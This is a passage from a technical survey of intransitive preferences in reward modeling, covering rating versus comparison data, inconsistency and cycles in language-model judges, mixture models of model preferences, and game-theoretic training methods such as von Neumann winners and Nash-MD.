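Some annotators explained their answers. One instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question that used the word "peeling", and neither response contained a blank. Two of the three people who compared the responses preferred the second, one of them because the first was more boring. The people who rated the responses gave the first a 4 and the second a 2, because the second broke more of the rules. Annotators seem to weigh qualities differently when they rate than when they compare, but the direction of the difference isn't consistent. Bansal and colleagues describe annotators who rated denser responses higher but put accuracy first when they compared, whereas in this example the comparers favored the denser response.

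The format also affected which reward model looked better. The researchers trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each model to pick the best of 64 responses to new instructions. They then evaluated the picks against responses from an older OpenAI model.

- When people compared the responses directly, the picks of the comparison-trained model won 45.1% of the time and those of the rating-trained model won 39.2%. Random picks won 33.9%.
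- When people rated each response separately, the rating-trained model came out slightly ahead, with a gain of 5 points over random picks against 4.3.

The same pattern appeared with GPT-3.5 as the evaluator after the researchers converted the ratings into comparisons and trained both reward models with the same loss. The difference therefore came from the judgements, not the training method.

Later human data suggest that the two formats can be about equally useful for training. *HelpSteer2-Preference*, released in 2024 by Zhilin Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA, added comparisons to a dataset of responses that annotators had already rated. The best reward model trained on the ratings and the best trained on the comparisons alone scored within about a point of each other on RewardBench, which tests how often a model picks the better of two responses. A model trained on the ratings and then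 the comparisons scored 94.1%, the highest on the benchmark's leaderboard at the time.

This is consistent with the earlier measurement, because RewardBench contains few of the near-ties where most disagreements between ratings and comparisons occur. Its pairs were checked by hand to make sure that one response was better. The improvement from combining the formats also suggests that each records information the other doesn't.

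### Judges that contradict their own scores

Developers now often replace human raters with a language-model judge, a language model that scores or compares outputs. GPT-3.5 was the judge in the experiment above. A judge can score and compare the same responses without fatigue or memory of earlier answers affecting the results, so researchers can test directly whether its scores and comparisons agree.

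In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) measured two kinds of inconsistency. Scores conflict with comparisons when the response with the higher score fails to win, or when responses with equal scores don't tie. Comparisons can also conflict with each other by violating transitivity. To measure this second kind, they counted the share of sets of four or five responses to the same question that contained at least one violation. A remedy they tried reduced both kinds.

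| Judge | Score conflicts | With the remedy | Sets of five with a violation | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.7% | 29.2% | 54.7% | 17.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.7% | 23.8% | 37.0% | 8.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.3% | 14.9% | 15.2% | 4.4% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 22.6% | 24.3% | 6.0% |

The violation rates look high partly because each set of five contains ten triples, and one inconsistent triple makes the whole set inconsistent. With sets of four, the rate for Llama-3.1-70B is 7.2%. Most violations involve ties. If a judge calls A and B equal and B and C equal but prefers A to C, the set counts as inconsistent, although the judge may only have missed small differences within the first two pairs.

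Wang and colleagues' remedy is to average the judge's possible scores, weighted by the probability it assigns to each, instead of taking the most likely score. Suppose a judge gives one response a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and another a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 3. The most likely score is 4 for both, but the averages are 4.4 and 3.6. They also ask for scores out of 100 instead of 5. For Llama-3.1-70B, either change alone reduced the rate of score conflicts from 23.3% to about 17% or 18%, and the two together reduced it to 14.9%.

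Evaluators usually ask a judge to compare two responses twice, reversing the order the second time, and record a tie if the answers differ. A newer method instead adds up each response's probabilities from both orders. If a judge favors A with probability 0.55 when A comes first and 0.20 when B comes first, the usual method records a tie. The newer method picks B, because the totals are 0.75 for A and 1.25 for B.

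Removing ties improves a judge's consistency much more than its accuracy. For Llama-3.1-70B, the share of sets with a violation fell by more than two-thirds, while the share of comparisons that matched the reference answers rose only from 80.4% to 81.6%. Part of that gain is automatic, because a tie counted as an error whenever the reference answer was not a tie.

Bigger judges were not always more consistent. Gemma-2-9B had fewer inconsistencies than Gemma-2-27B, and GPT-4o had more than Llama-3.1-70B. A version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to reason step by step had score conflicts on 58.8% of pairs, about twice the rate of the ordinary version. The researchers suspect that training on mathematics had damaged its ability to judge.

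The averages also keep information that is lost when only the most likely score is used. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, asked judges to score RewardBench responses from 1 to 9. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely scores tied on 35% of pairs, but its average scores picked the right response in 69% of those ties. Using the averages raised its overall accuracy from 72.2% to 79.3%. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning first often made the results worse, because after writing out one line of argument it put nearly all its probability on a single score.

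In the same experiments, whether scoring or comparing was more accurate depended on the judge. GPT-4o was more accurate when it compared responses directly, at 90.5% against 88.0% with average scores. Llama-3.1-8B was more accurate when it scored them, at 79.3% against 74.2%.

Using averages also avoids cycles that can arise from comparing individual scores when a judge's scores vary from one reading to the next. Suppose a judge gives each of three responses one of three scores with equal probability: 2, 4 or 9 for A; 1, 6 or 8 for B; and 3, 5 or 7 for C. If someone draws one score for each response and compares them, A beats B five times in nine, B beats C five times in nine, and C beats A five times in nine. Mathematicians call dice with this property intransitive. All three responses average 5, so comparing averages gives a three-way tie.

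### Cycles in a judge's comparisons

Violations that involve ties are different from strict cycles, which no scores can reproduce. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) looked for cycles in AlpacaEval, a benchmark that ranks language models by how often a judge prefers their responses to those of a fixed baseline model. They took three models at a time and counted the instructions on which the judge's preferences among the three responses were intransitive. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the share was 4% when the models were far apart in quality and 8.5% when all three were close. With GPT-3.5, it was between 21% and 23% regardless of which models were compared, not far below the 25% that coin flips would produce.

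This hard measure ignores how strongly the judge prefers each response. If a judge is certain that A beats B and that B beats C, the measure treats a 49% chance of A beating C the same as a 0% chance. Xu and colleagues added a soft measure of how far each pair's observed win rate is from the rate that a Bradley–Terry model would predict from the other two pairs. It is zero exactly when the cycle sum is zero. For GPT-4-Turbo, the soft measure was 0.112 when all three models were far apart and 0.122 when the top two were close, although the hard measure was 3.98% in both cases.

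Much of the intransitivity came from the order in which the judge saw the responses. For GPT-3.5, the order changed at least one of the three preferences on more than 96% of instructions. GPT-4-Turbo was less sensitive, and averaging its answers over both orders removed between 17% and 44% of the intransitive cases that occurred when the order was chosen at random. Some cases remained even where order made no difference. Letting the judge declare ties and asking it to reason step by step each made intransitivity more common.

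A language-model judge that favors whichever response comes first can produce cycles among responses that every human reader would rank the same way. Cycles in its answers are therefore not evidence that the people it stands in for have cyclic preferences. Transitive answers wouldn't show that people are consistent either. To test that, researchers would need repeated comparisons from the people themselves, as in the experiments on gambles.

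#### Rankings that depend on the baseline

Across all instructions, no three of the 20 models formed a strict cycle, but milder inconsistencies still affected the rankings. GPT-4-Turbo's responses won 50% of the time against GPT-4o's, which won 68% of the time against Claude 3 Opus's. From these rates, a Bradley–Terry model predicts that GPT-4-Turbo's responses would also win 68% of the time against Claude 3 Opus's, but they won 72%. When Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models in turn as the baseline, only 20% of models kept the same rank throughout.

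A ranking can change with the baseline even when the judge is consistent on every instruction. Suppose the three applicants in the hiring table are language models, the three criteria are instructions, and the marks are a judge's scores for each response. With A as the baseline, C wins on two of the three instructions and B wins on one, so C ranks above B. With C as the baseline, B wins on two and A wins on one, so B beats C directly even though the first ranking put C above B. This kind of change can come from pooling the instructions, which act like the voters in Condorcet's paradox.

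Xu and colleagues' solution is to compare every model with every other and fit Bradley–Terry scores to the results. This increased the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on responses, from 95.0% to 96.4% after a correction for response length. To reduce the number of comparisons, they also propose using current scores to choose each new model's opponents, gradually narrowing the search to models of similar strength. Adding a model to a leaderboard of 20 then takes about five match-ups instead of 19.

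#### Close pairs and distant pairs

Inconsistency matters less if it occurs mainly between options that are almost equally good. Under a Bradley–Terry model, a response that scores 0.1 higher than another should win only 52% of the time, so a judge that reverses itself on such a pair is behaving as the model predicts. If the gap is 3, the better response should win 95% of the time, and a reversal is probably a mistake.

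*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) tested six language models as judges on 200 school texts that teachers had compared for readability and 200 student essays that people had graded. The models compared texts within each collection, seeing each pair in both orders. On the readability pairs, GPT-5.4-mini gave the same answer in both orders for 66% of the closest quarter and 96% of the most distant quarter.

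A judge's overall consistency poorly predicted how well it ranked the texts. Gemma-3-4B kept its verdict on only 22% of the readability pairs, against 78% for GPT-5.4-nano, yet its ranking correlated with the teachers' almost as strongly (0.68 against 0.69). Across the 12 combinations of judge and collection, only consistency on distant pairs had a statistically significant relationship with ranking accuracy. With so few combinations, the test may have missed a moderate relationship between overall consistency and ranking accuracy.

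Brocai and Becker found no strict cycles for any judge in either collection. Between 4% and 29% of triples were intransitive in the weaker sense of having two ties and one winner. One reason there were no strict cycles is that the scoring rule counted any answer that changed with the order as a tie, so a cycle required all six answers, two for each pair, to point the same way around it. The tasks may be another reason. Readability and essay quality are each close to a single criterion, whereas a judge comparing chatbot responses has to weigh several, including accuracy, clarity and safety, so cycles like the one in the hiring table can arise more easily.

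Filtering out contradictory labels by dropping every pair on which a judge reverses itself mainly removes close pairs. These pairs affect the overall ranking least, but they are needed to separate responses of similar quality.

### Several orderings in one model

Besides using language models as judges in place of people, researchers ask them for their own preferences, such as which of two jokes is funnier, and treat the answers as evidence of the models' values. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested whether such answers could come from a single ranking plus random error in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*.

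Seven open-weight models each completed four tasks, with 50 options per task. Two tasks were matters of opinion: choosing the funnier of two jokes, and choosing which of two people a runaway car should hit, based on dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online experiment. The other two had correct answers: which of two American cities has more people, and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. Each model received all 1,225 pairs in a task many times, in both orders, with four wordings of the question and random labels for the options.

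Their test relies on strong stochastic transitivity. If each option has a fixed score, and the model adds independent random errors from the same distribution to both scores before picking the higher, its choices must satisfy this condition whatever the distribution is. The researchers ordered each set of three options by average win rate and measured how far the first option's win rate over the third fell below the larger of the other two rates, first over second and second over third. They then simulated how large this shortfall would be by chance if win rates depended only on differences in score.

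The test rejected a single noisy ordering for nearly all combinations of model and task. When the researchers repeated it with fixed wording and order, it rejected a single ordering for every combination. Some of the violations were strict cycles. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

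#### A mixture of Bradley–Terry models

The explanation that Chawla and colleagues propose is the one Regenwetter and colleagues gave for people, that choices come from a mixture of transitive rankings. In their model, each answer starts with a random draw of one component, which has its own set of scores θ. If the draw gives component k, the probability of choosing option i over option j is

αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) / (1 + e^−(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ)).

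The number αₖ is the chance that the language model picks at random, regardless of the scores. The researchers added it because models often say that they can't decide and will choose randomly, especially in moral dilemmas. They allowed up to five components and reported the effective number of components, which is 2 when two components each produce half of the answers and about 1.4 when they produce 90% and 10%.

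| Model | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

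An asterisk marks a fit that did not converge properly. The highest component counts are also uncertain, because in simulations the method recovered up to four components well but did worse with five.

A model with more components has more adjustable numbers, so it nearly always fits existing data better. To check for this, the researchers hid all the answers for a fifth of the pairs, fitted the models to the rest, and predicted the hidden choices. The mixture matched or beat a single Bradley–Terry model in most cases, with the largest gains on half-lives and moral dilemmas.

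The gains were small or absent on jokes and city populations. Chawla and colleagues say these are the tasks where one component is nearly enough, but by their own counts OLMo 3 7B has 4.86 effective components on city populations, and five of the seven models have more than one on jokes. Where extra components don't improve predictions, there is little reason to think they correspond to anything in the language model.

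In eight of the 28 combinations, the fitted mixture had only one component, which amounts to a single noisy ordering. Yet with wording and order held fixed, the test rejected a single ordering in those cases too, so the mixture cannot explain their violations. One possible source, which the researchers acknowledge, is correlated errors for different options. Another is that the language model compares options criterion by criterion with a curved difference function, as in Tversky's model.

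#### What the components mean

The moral dilemmas offer the best case for interpreting the components as values. Chawla and colleagues also fitted the mixture to human answers from the Moral Machine. The largest component, with 59% of the weight, protected children and pregnant women. A second, with 26%, protected doctors and executives at the expense of children and pregnant women. Gemma 4 31B's single ordering resembled the largest human component, with a rank correlation of 0.68. Gemma 3 12B's two components resembled neither of these human components.

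The human components probably reflect differences between people, since the data combine answers from many participants. A language model's training data also comes from many people, and the researchers suggest that the model has absorbed their separate perspectives, which they call a "parliament of thoughts".

This interpretation is less convincing because multiple components also appeared in the factual tasks. Two of DeepSeek-R1 14B's components, with a combined weight of 41%, ranked Denver as the third-largest of the 50 cities, while its main component ranked it 41st. These rankings differ on a matter of fact, so they don't reflect different systems of value. Chawla and colleagues describe these components as structured confusion about particular items, and the same kind of confusion could produce components in the moral task.

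The data also can't show that the model ever uses one ordering for more than one answer, because every comparison was a separate prompt. Birnbaum could separate changing preferences from errors because he knew which answers a person had given in the same session. Asking for several comparisons in one conversation would be a better test. If the model draws one ordering and uses it throughout the conversation, its answers should be transitive, apart from errors. Researchers could also look for cycles in which the model makes each of the three choices more than two-thirds of the time, which no mixture of rankings can produce.

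### Fitting one utility function to a model's choices

An earlier study, *Utility Engineering* (2025), reached a very different conclusion from similar data. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of about 500, ranging from small gifts to world events. They fitted one utility function to each model's choices and found that it fitted larger models better. Among the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples of outcomes formed a cycle. They took this as evidence that language models develop coherent values as they get larger.

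The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they test different kinds of agreement. Mazeika and colleagues mainly test whether a score predicts which option a model usually picks, while Chawla and colleagues test whether a score can explain how often the model picks it. A language model can pass the first test and fail the second, like the thesis adviser with rates of 90%, 90% and 70%.

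The utility function in the earlier study is also more flexible than the models rejected by Chawla and colleagues' later test. It gives each option a normal distribution with its own mean and spread, whereas the errors in those models all have the same spread. Suppose A, B and C have means of 2, 1 and 0, and standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 3. Then A beats B 92% of the time, B beats C 63% of the time, and A beats C 74% of the time. These rates violate strong stochastic transitivity, although each option has a single utility distribution. Rejecting errors with equal spread therefore doesn't rule out this kind of utility function. Strict cycles such as GPT-OSS 20B's do rule it out, because under it the option with the higher mean always wins more than half the time.

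The choice of options may also explain some of the difference. A list that runs from small gifts to world events contains many pairs that are far apart, and judges rarely contradict themselves on such pairs. Fifty jokes or fifty strangers in the path of a car are probably closer together, so the same judges could have a low rate of cycles on the first kind of list and a much higher rate on the second.

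A good fit also doesn't show that a model has only one ordering. If a model followed one ranking on 70% of occasions and another on 30%, the majority choice in every pair would match the first ranking, and a single utility function would predict all the majorities. But someone who asked a question once would get an answer from the second ranking 30% of the time. For the moral dilemmas, Chawla and colleagues found pairs of models whose overall rankings were similar although some of their components disagreed, and other pairs whose overall rankings differed although some components matched.

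## Models and agents that keep the cycles

A pairwise model can reproduce a cycle exactly, but a developer still has to choose a response. In the running example, annotators prefer response A to B 81.8% of the time, B to C 73.1% and C to A 62.2%. Whichever response the developer chooses, a majority prefers another one. Game theory offers a way to choose without scores, by picking a response at random with the right probabilities.

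### The von Neumann winner

In a game between two players, each names a response without seeing the other's choice, and the player whose response an annotator prefers wins. A player who always names A will lose 62.2% of the time to one who always names C. But players may also draw their response from a lottery. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that some lottery, called the von Neumann winner, wins at least half the time, on average, against anything the opponent does.

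To find the lottery here, let a, b and c be its probabilities of drawing A, B and C. The margins, which are the majorities minus 50%, are 0.318 for A over B, 0.231 for B over C and 0.122 for C over A. Against an opponent who always names A, the lottery gains 0.122 when it draws C and loses 0.318 when it draws B, so it breaks even if 0.122c = 0.318b. Breaking even against opponents who always name B or always name C requires 0.318a = 0.231c and 0.231b = 0.122a, respectively. The solution is about 34% A, 18% B and 47% C.

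The lottery draws each response with probability proportional to the margin between the other two. A beats B by the largest margin, so the lottery most often draws C, the only response that beats A, although the Bradley–Terry fit ranks C last.

| Choice | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 50% | 81.8% | 37.8% | 56.5% |
| Always C | 62.2% | 26.9% | 50% | 46.4% |
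| The lottery | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A scores highest because it does best on average, whereas the lottery does best in the worst case. A chatbot has no opponent, so optimizing for the worst case needs some justification. The usual justification is that people would not prefer any alternative to the lottery more than half the time.

The von Neumann winner is a lottery over the options. If one option beats every other by a majority, the lottery always selects that option, so it randomizes only when no such option exists.

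*Preference learning along multiple criteria* (Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues, 2021) mentions another advantage of the von Neumann winner over the Borda count: near-copies of an option don't distort the result. If the list contains four identical copies of A, C has the highest Borda count, at 55.1% against 53.9% for each copy of A. The von Neumann winner still gives the copies a total probability of 34%.

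### Training a language model towards the lottery

A language model is already a lottery over responses, so developers can train it towards the von Neumann winner. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) replace the reward model with a pairwise model that reads a prompt and two responses. They then look for a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Both players have the same options, so it is an equilibrium for both to play the von Neumann winner.

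They also penalise the language model for moving away from a reference model, usually the one that training starts from. The penalty is a constant τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The penalty makes the equilibrium unique but also changes it. With a reference model that gives A, B and C equally often, the equilibrium is about 36% A, 18% B and 46% C when τ is 0.01. When τ is 0.1, it is about 43% A, 21% B and 36% C, so A becomes the most common response.

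Their algorithm, Nash-MD, repeats three steps with a step size η:

1. Form an opponent by mixing the current model with the reference model. The opponent's probability for each response is proportional to the current model's probability to the power 1 − ητ, times the reference model's to the power ητ.
2. Find how often each response beats the opponent's responses.
3. Multiply the opponent's probability for each response by e to the power of η times that win rate, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1. The result is the new model.

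Simpler forms of self-play can circle around the equilibrium forever. In those methods only the average of all past models converges, so a developer would have to store many large models. Munos and colleagues prove that the current model itself converges under Nash-MD. After T steps, its divergence from the equilibrium is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). With τ at 0.1, this guarantees a divergence below 0.1 after about 8,000 steps. The proof covers a table with a separate adjustable probability for each response and doesn't extend to neural networks.

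To train a neural network, the method draws one response from the current model and one from an opponent, and uses the pairwise model's preference as the reward. The experiments compared 14 models on a summarisation task, with Google's PaLM 2 as the judge. The best model trained against an opponent that mixed in the starting model with a weight of 12.5%. It beat all 13 others, including a model trained on an ordinary reward, against which it won 59.8% of the time. Against the same reward-trained model, a model trained only against itself won 48.9% of the time, and one trained only against the starting model won 14.8%.

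Munos and colleagues say these tests don't show that their method is better, because the two approaches used different learned models of preference. The tests also provide little evidence about cycles, since one model beat all the others.

The theoretical arguments for pairwise models are stronger. A reward model's scores can depend on which pairs annotators saw most often, as earlier examples showed. With enough data, a pairwise model learns the share of people who prefer one response to another, and this share doesn't depend on how often the pair came up.

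Another argument for the equilibrium is that it changes little when the population changes slightly. Suppose one type of user always prefers response Y to X, a second prefers X to Z, and a third prefers Z to Y, and each is indifferent about the other pairs. If the types are equally common, Y beats X, X beats Z, and Z beats Y, each two-thirds of the time. If the first type becomes slightly rarer, a reward model ranks X first, and training for the highest reward produces X every time. If that type becomes slightly more common, training produces Y every time. In both cases, the equilibrium still gives each response a probability close to one-third.

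Munos and colleagues consider this lottery fairer to a diverse population, but without information about the user, it is as likely to give X to someone who prefers Y as to anyone else.

A system with a higher average reward can have a lower win rate, even when a Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly. Suppose one system always gives a response with a reward of 0, while another gives a response with a reward of 10 30% of the time and −2 otherwise. The second has a higher average reward (1.6), but people prefer its responses only 38% of the time. If a developer can choose any single response, the conflict disappears, because the response with the highest reward also wins the most comparisons.

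### Win rates on several criteria

The von Neumann winner relies on the assumption that when people judge a lottery, its win rate is the average of the win rates of the options in it. Bhatia and colleagues question this using the example of two driving programs for a car, one built for comfort and one for speed. If 60% of people prefer the comfortable program, then under averaging an even mixture of the two would win only 45% of the time against it. Yet people may prefer a car that is fairly comfortable and fairly quick over one running either program alone.

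Their solution is to collect comparisons on each criterion separately and assume averaging only within a criterion. The method needs a table of win rates for each criterion and a target set, which lists the acceptable combinations of win rates. One target set might require at least 40% on both comfort and speed. Another might require at least 30% on each and a total of at least 90%.

The Blackwell winner is named after the mathematician David Blackwell, who studied games with several payoffs in 1956. It is the lottery that comes closest to the target set against whichever rival keeps it furthest away. Suppose the comfortable program beats the fast one 80% of the time on comfort but loses 80% of the time on speed, and the target is at least 40% on both.

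| Choice | Against the comfortable program (comfort, speed) | Against the fast program (comfort, speed) | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable program | 50%, 50% | 80%, 20% | 20 points |
| Fast program | 20%, 80% | 50%, 50% | 20 points |
| Even mixture | 35%, 65% | 65%, 35% | 5 points |

If distance means the largest shortfall on any criterion, the even mixture is the Blackwell winner.

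A weighted combination of criteria is a special case. A developer can merge the two tables into one, with weight w on comfort and 1 − w on speed, and find its von Neumann winner. This is the same as using the target set in which w times the comfort rate plus 1 − w times the speed rate is at least 50%. In the example, the winner is the comfortable program if w is above one half and the fast one if w is below one half. Every lottery ties when the weights are equal, so no weights single out the even mixture. Bhatia and colleagues prove that such cases exist in general. With one criterion and a target of at least 50%, the Blackwell winner is the von Neumann winner.

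#### The driving study

Bhatia and colleagues tested the idea with five simulated driving programs, labeled A to E. In the first phase, 50 online participants watched the programs drive on an empty road, around cones and among other cars. They compared every pair on aggressiveness, predictability, speed, caution and collision risk, and chose the program they would rather ride with. Program C won all its overall comparisons, so it was the von Neumann winner. It also won under all nine sets of weights the researchers tried.

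The researchers fixed two target sets in advance, and each produced a mixture of programs. In the second phase, 41 participants compared these mixtures with the original programs. One mixture, mostly E (65%) and C (31%), beat C, with 66% of participants preferring the mixture (p = 0.0298). The other mixture was spread more widely across the programs and lost to C, which 71% preferred.

The first result is weak evidence. The hypothesis required only one of the two mixtures to beat C, and a standard correction for two attempts would lower the significance threshold to 0.025, which the result would just miss.

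The results are better evidence that averaging fails. Averaging the first phase's overall win rates predicts that the successful mixture would beat C 42% of the time and that the other mixture would beat C 40% of the time. The observed rates were 66% and 29%. Sampling error or differences between the two groups of participants may explain some of this gap.

The mixtures also differed from ordinary lotteries because the car drew a new program every 18 time steps, so it could change its driving style several times on an 80-step course. Participants were judging a blend of styles, and a blend can be better than every style in it without violating any theory of how people value lotteries. A car that drew one program at the start and kept it would be a better test.

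Someone also has to choose the target set, just as someone has to choose weights, and Bhatia and colleagues leave open whether this could be automated. The number of comparisons needed grows with the square of the number of options, because every pair has its own win rate on each criterion. Comparing every pair is manageable for five driving programs, but a chatbot can give far too many different responses, so a pairwise model for language has to predict preferences between responses that nobody has compared.

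### Giving each response a vector

Many pairwise models for language process both responses together, so comparing every pair in a long list is slow, and swapping the two responses can change the answer. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid both problems with the General Preference Model. It processes each response once to produce a vector, then uses a formula to calculate the preference between any two responses from their vectors.

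With two numbers per response, if response i has the vector (xᵢ, yᵢ), the log-odds of i over j are

s(i, j) = xᵢyⱼ − yᵢxⱼ.

Swapping i and j changes only the sign. This property, called skew-symmetry, ensures that the order of the responses can't affect the prediction. Longer vectors work the same way, with one such term for each successive pair of numbers.

If we draw each vector as an arrow from a central point, a response beats every response whose arrow is less than half a turn anticlockwise from its own, so three arrows spread around the circle form a cycle. For example, the vectors (1, 0) for A, (0, 1.5) for B and (−2/3, −1/2) for C give log-odds of 1.5 for A over B, 1.0 for B over C and 0.5 for C over A, as in the running example.

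The Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which the second number is 1 for every response, so the formula becomes xᵢ − xⱼ, the difference between two scores. Zhang and colleagues prove that longer vectors, with 2k numbers each, can reproduce any set of log-odds among k responses.

They report nearly perfect accuracy on data with cyclic preferences, where a Bradley–Terry model did no better than guessing, as the theory predicts for a balanced cycle. They also report higher accuracy than Bradley–Terry on RewardBench, but a more flexible model could achieve that even if the data contained no cycles.

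### One response that beats a whole cycle

Real preferences might combine a cycle with a clear winner. Three mediocre responses could each have a different strength and form a cycle, while a fourth is better than all of them. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, published in May 2026, proves that the General Preference Model can't always represent this pattern.

With two numbers per response, a response beats only those whose arrows are less than half a turn anticlockwise from its own. If a fourth response beat all three responses in a cycle, their arrows would therefore fit inside a half circle. The first of the three, going anticlockwise, would then beat the other two, so they couldn't form a cycle.

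Four numbers per response are enough to represent a cycle of three responses and a fourth response that beats all three. The first two numbers can encode the cycle, with both set to zero for the fourth response. The last two can be the same for every member of the cycle, so they don't affect comparisons within it, while the fourth response has a pair that beats the shared pair.

The paper also claims that, however many numbers the vectors contain, there is a cycle for which no response beats every member. The proof spaces the members' arrows evenly around a circle and repeats this arrangement in every pair of numbers. Any other response's log-odds of beating each member then follow a sine wave around the circle, so they can't all be positive when the cycle has enough members.

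This proof does not establish the full theorem, because it fixes the vectors in advance. If the vectors were not fixed, a model could represent the same winners with the four-number arrangement, whatever the length of the cycle.

The conclusion does hold if the model must match the exact log-odds. For example, suppose five responses form a loop in which each beats the next with log-odds of 1 and splits evenly with the two that are not its neighbors. Each response's log-odds against the others add up to zero. A model that represents each response as a vector of four numbers can reproduce these log-odds only if the five vectors also add up to zero. Any sixth response's log-odds against the five must then add up to zero, so it can't beat them all. Longer loops with an odd number of responses give similar examples for longer vectors.

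The proposed remedy is the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model, which adds an ordinary score r to the vector formula:

s(i, j) = r(i) − r(j) + (cyclic term from the two vectors).

Because the vectors all have length 1, the cyclic term has a limit, and a response with a high enough score beats every member of any cycle. This split resembles HodgeRank's division into scores and a circular part, but matches it only if the vectors average zero. Otherwise, the cyclic term also favors some responses overall. In a trained model, the researchers found an average of about (0.13, −0.51), far from zero for vectors of length 1. They acknowledge that the cyclic term may account for some of the ordinary ranking.

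### Do the gains come from real cycles?

The researchers first tested the hybrid model on artificial cycles. They took prompts with four responses, each already rated on several criteria. They chose three responses so that the first beat the second, the second beat the third, and the third beat the first, each on a different criterion. They then labeled each pair by the criterion that fit the cycle. In some sets, they added a fourth response that beat the other three on all these criteria.

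On the sets with a fourth response, accuracy rose in two stages. It first rose from 50% to about 75% as the models learned that the fourth response beat the other three. Knowing this settles three of the six pairs, and guessing on the rest gives 75% accuracy overall. Accuracy then rose towards 100% as the models learned the cycle. The hybrid model completed the first stage faster and ended with higher accuracy than a General Preference Model with four numbers per response. With only two numbers per response, the General Preference Model failed to learn the cycle, which is consistent with the half-circle argument.

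The researchers constructed these cyclic preferences by changing the criterion from pair to pair, rather than collecting them from annotators. The test shows that the model can learn cycles when they exist, but it leaves open whether people's preferences contain them.

The researchers also trained the models on about 80,000 ordinary comparisons and tested them on RewardBench 2, in which a model must pick the best of four responses. They built each preference model from either Gemma-2B-it or the larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

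| Preference model | Gemma-2B-it | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 55.93% | 70.10% |
| General Preference Model, 2 numbers | 55.32% | 70.08% |
| General Preference Model, 4 numbers | 56.40% | 69.69% |
| Hybrid, 2 numbers and a score | 57.63% | 70.95% |
| Hybrid, 4 numbers and a score | 57.12% | 70.67% |

The best hybrid model scored 1.23 points higher than the best alternative with Gemma and 0.85 points higher with Llama. Cycles probably don't explain these gains. If they did, the General Preference Model should also have beaten Bradley–Terry, but it beat it in only one of four cases. More room for cycles should also have helped the hybrid model, but it did slightly worse with four numbers than with two. A test of picking correct answers over incorrect ones also doesn't require cycles, since scores can put the correct answer first.

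Apart from limits on the size of the numbers, a hybrid model with two numbers and a score is a restricted version of the General Preference Model with four numbers. The hybrid still performed better, so extra capacity doesn't fully explain its advantage either. The separate score may make the ordinary ranking easier to learn.

Small engineering choices had effects of a similar size. The researchers removed three features one at a time: a component that adjusts the cyclic term to the prompt, a limit on the scores, and the fixed length of the vectors. Across 12 tests, the change in average accuracy ranged from a drop of 1.14 points to a gain of 0.58, with gains in three tests. The tables give no error bars, so some differences between models may be noise.

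The paper emphasises the hybrid model's results on prompts with several equally correct answers. With Gemma, the hybrid model scored 39.22% on these prompts, against 37.25% for Bradley–Terry. All the percentages in this category are consistent with a set of 102 prompts, so the difference is two prompts with Gemma and one with Llama.

The strongest evidence against cycles comes from another experiment in the same paper. The researchers used the hybrid model to train a language model in three rounds of self-play. In round t, they gave the hybrid model's score a weight of 1 + λ/√t and its cyclic term a weight of 1 − λ/√t. They measured the results on AlpacaEval 2.0, with a correction for response length.

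| λ | Weight of the cyclic term in rounds 1, 2 and 3 | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2, 1.71, 1.58 | 38.66% |
| 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 40.62% |
| 1 | 0, 0.29, 0.42 | 41.90% |
| 2 | −1, −0.41, −0.15 | 40.15% |

The language model did best when the cyclic term had little weight. When λ was 2, its weight was negative in every round, so training pushed against whatever the cyclic term had learned. The win rate was still only half a point lower than with equal weights. The score's weight changed as well, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cyclic term, but it suggests that the term contributed little useful information.

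A more direct test would be to collect repeated human comparisons of three responses to the same prompt, find the triples with reliable cycles, and check whether the hybrid model predicts held-out choices on those triples better than a scalar model does. Giving the scalar model the same number of extra parameters would help separate the effect of modeling cycles from the effect of added capacity.

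### Why cyclic models are harder to fit

A Bradley–Terry model is easy to fit to a table of comparisons because its log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability it gives to the observed choices, is a concave function of the scores. A concave function has no lower peaks where a search could get stuck, so any method that keeps moving uphill will reach the best fit. In *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, Makhijani and Ugander (2018) proved that no model that allows cycles can have a concave log-likelihood if it calculates each choice probability from parameters attached to the two options.

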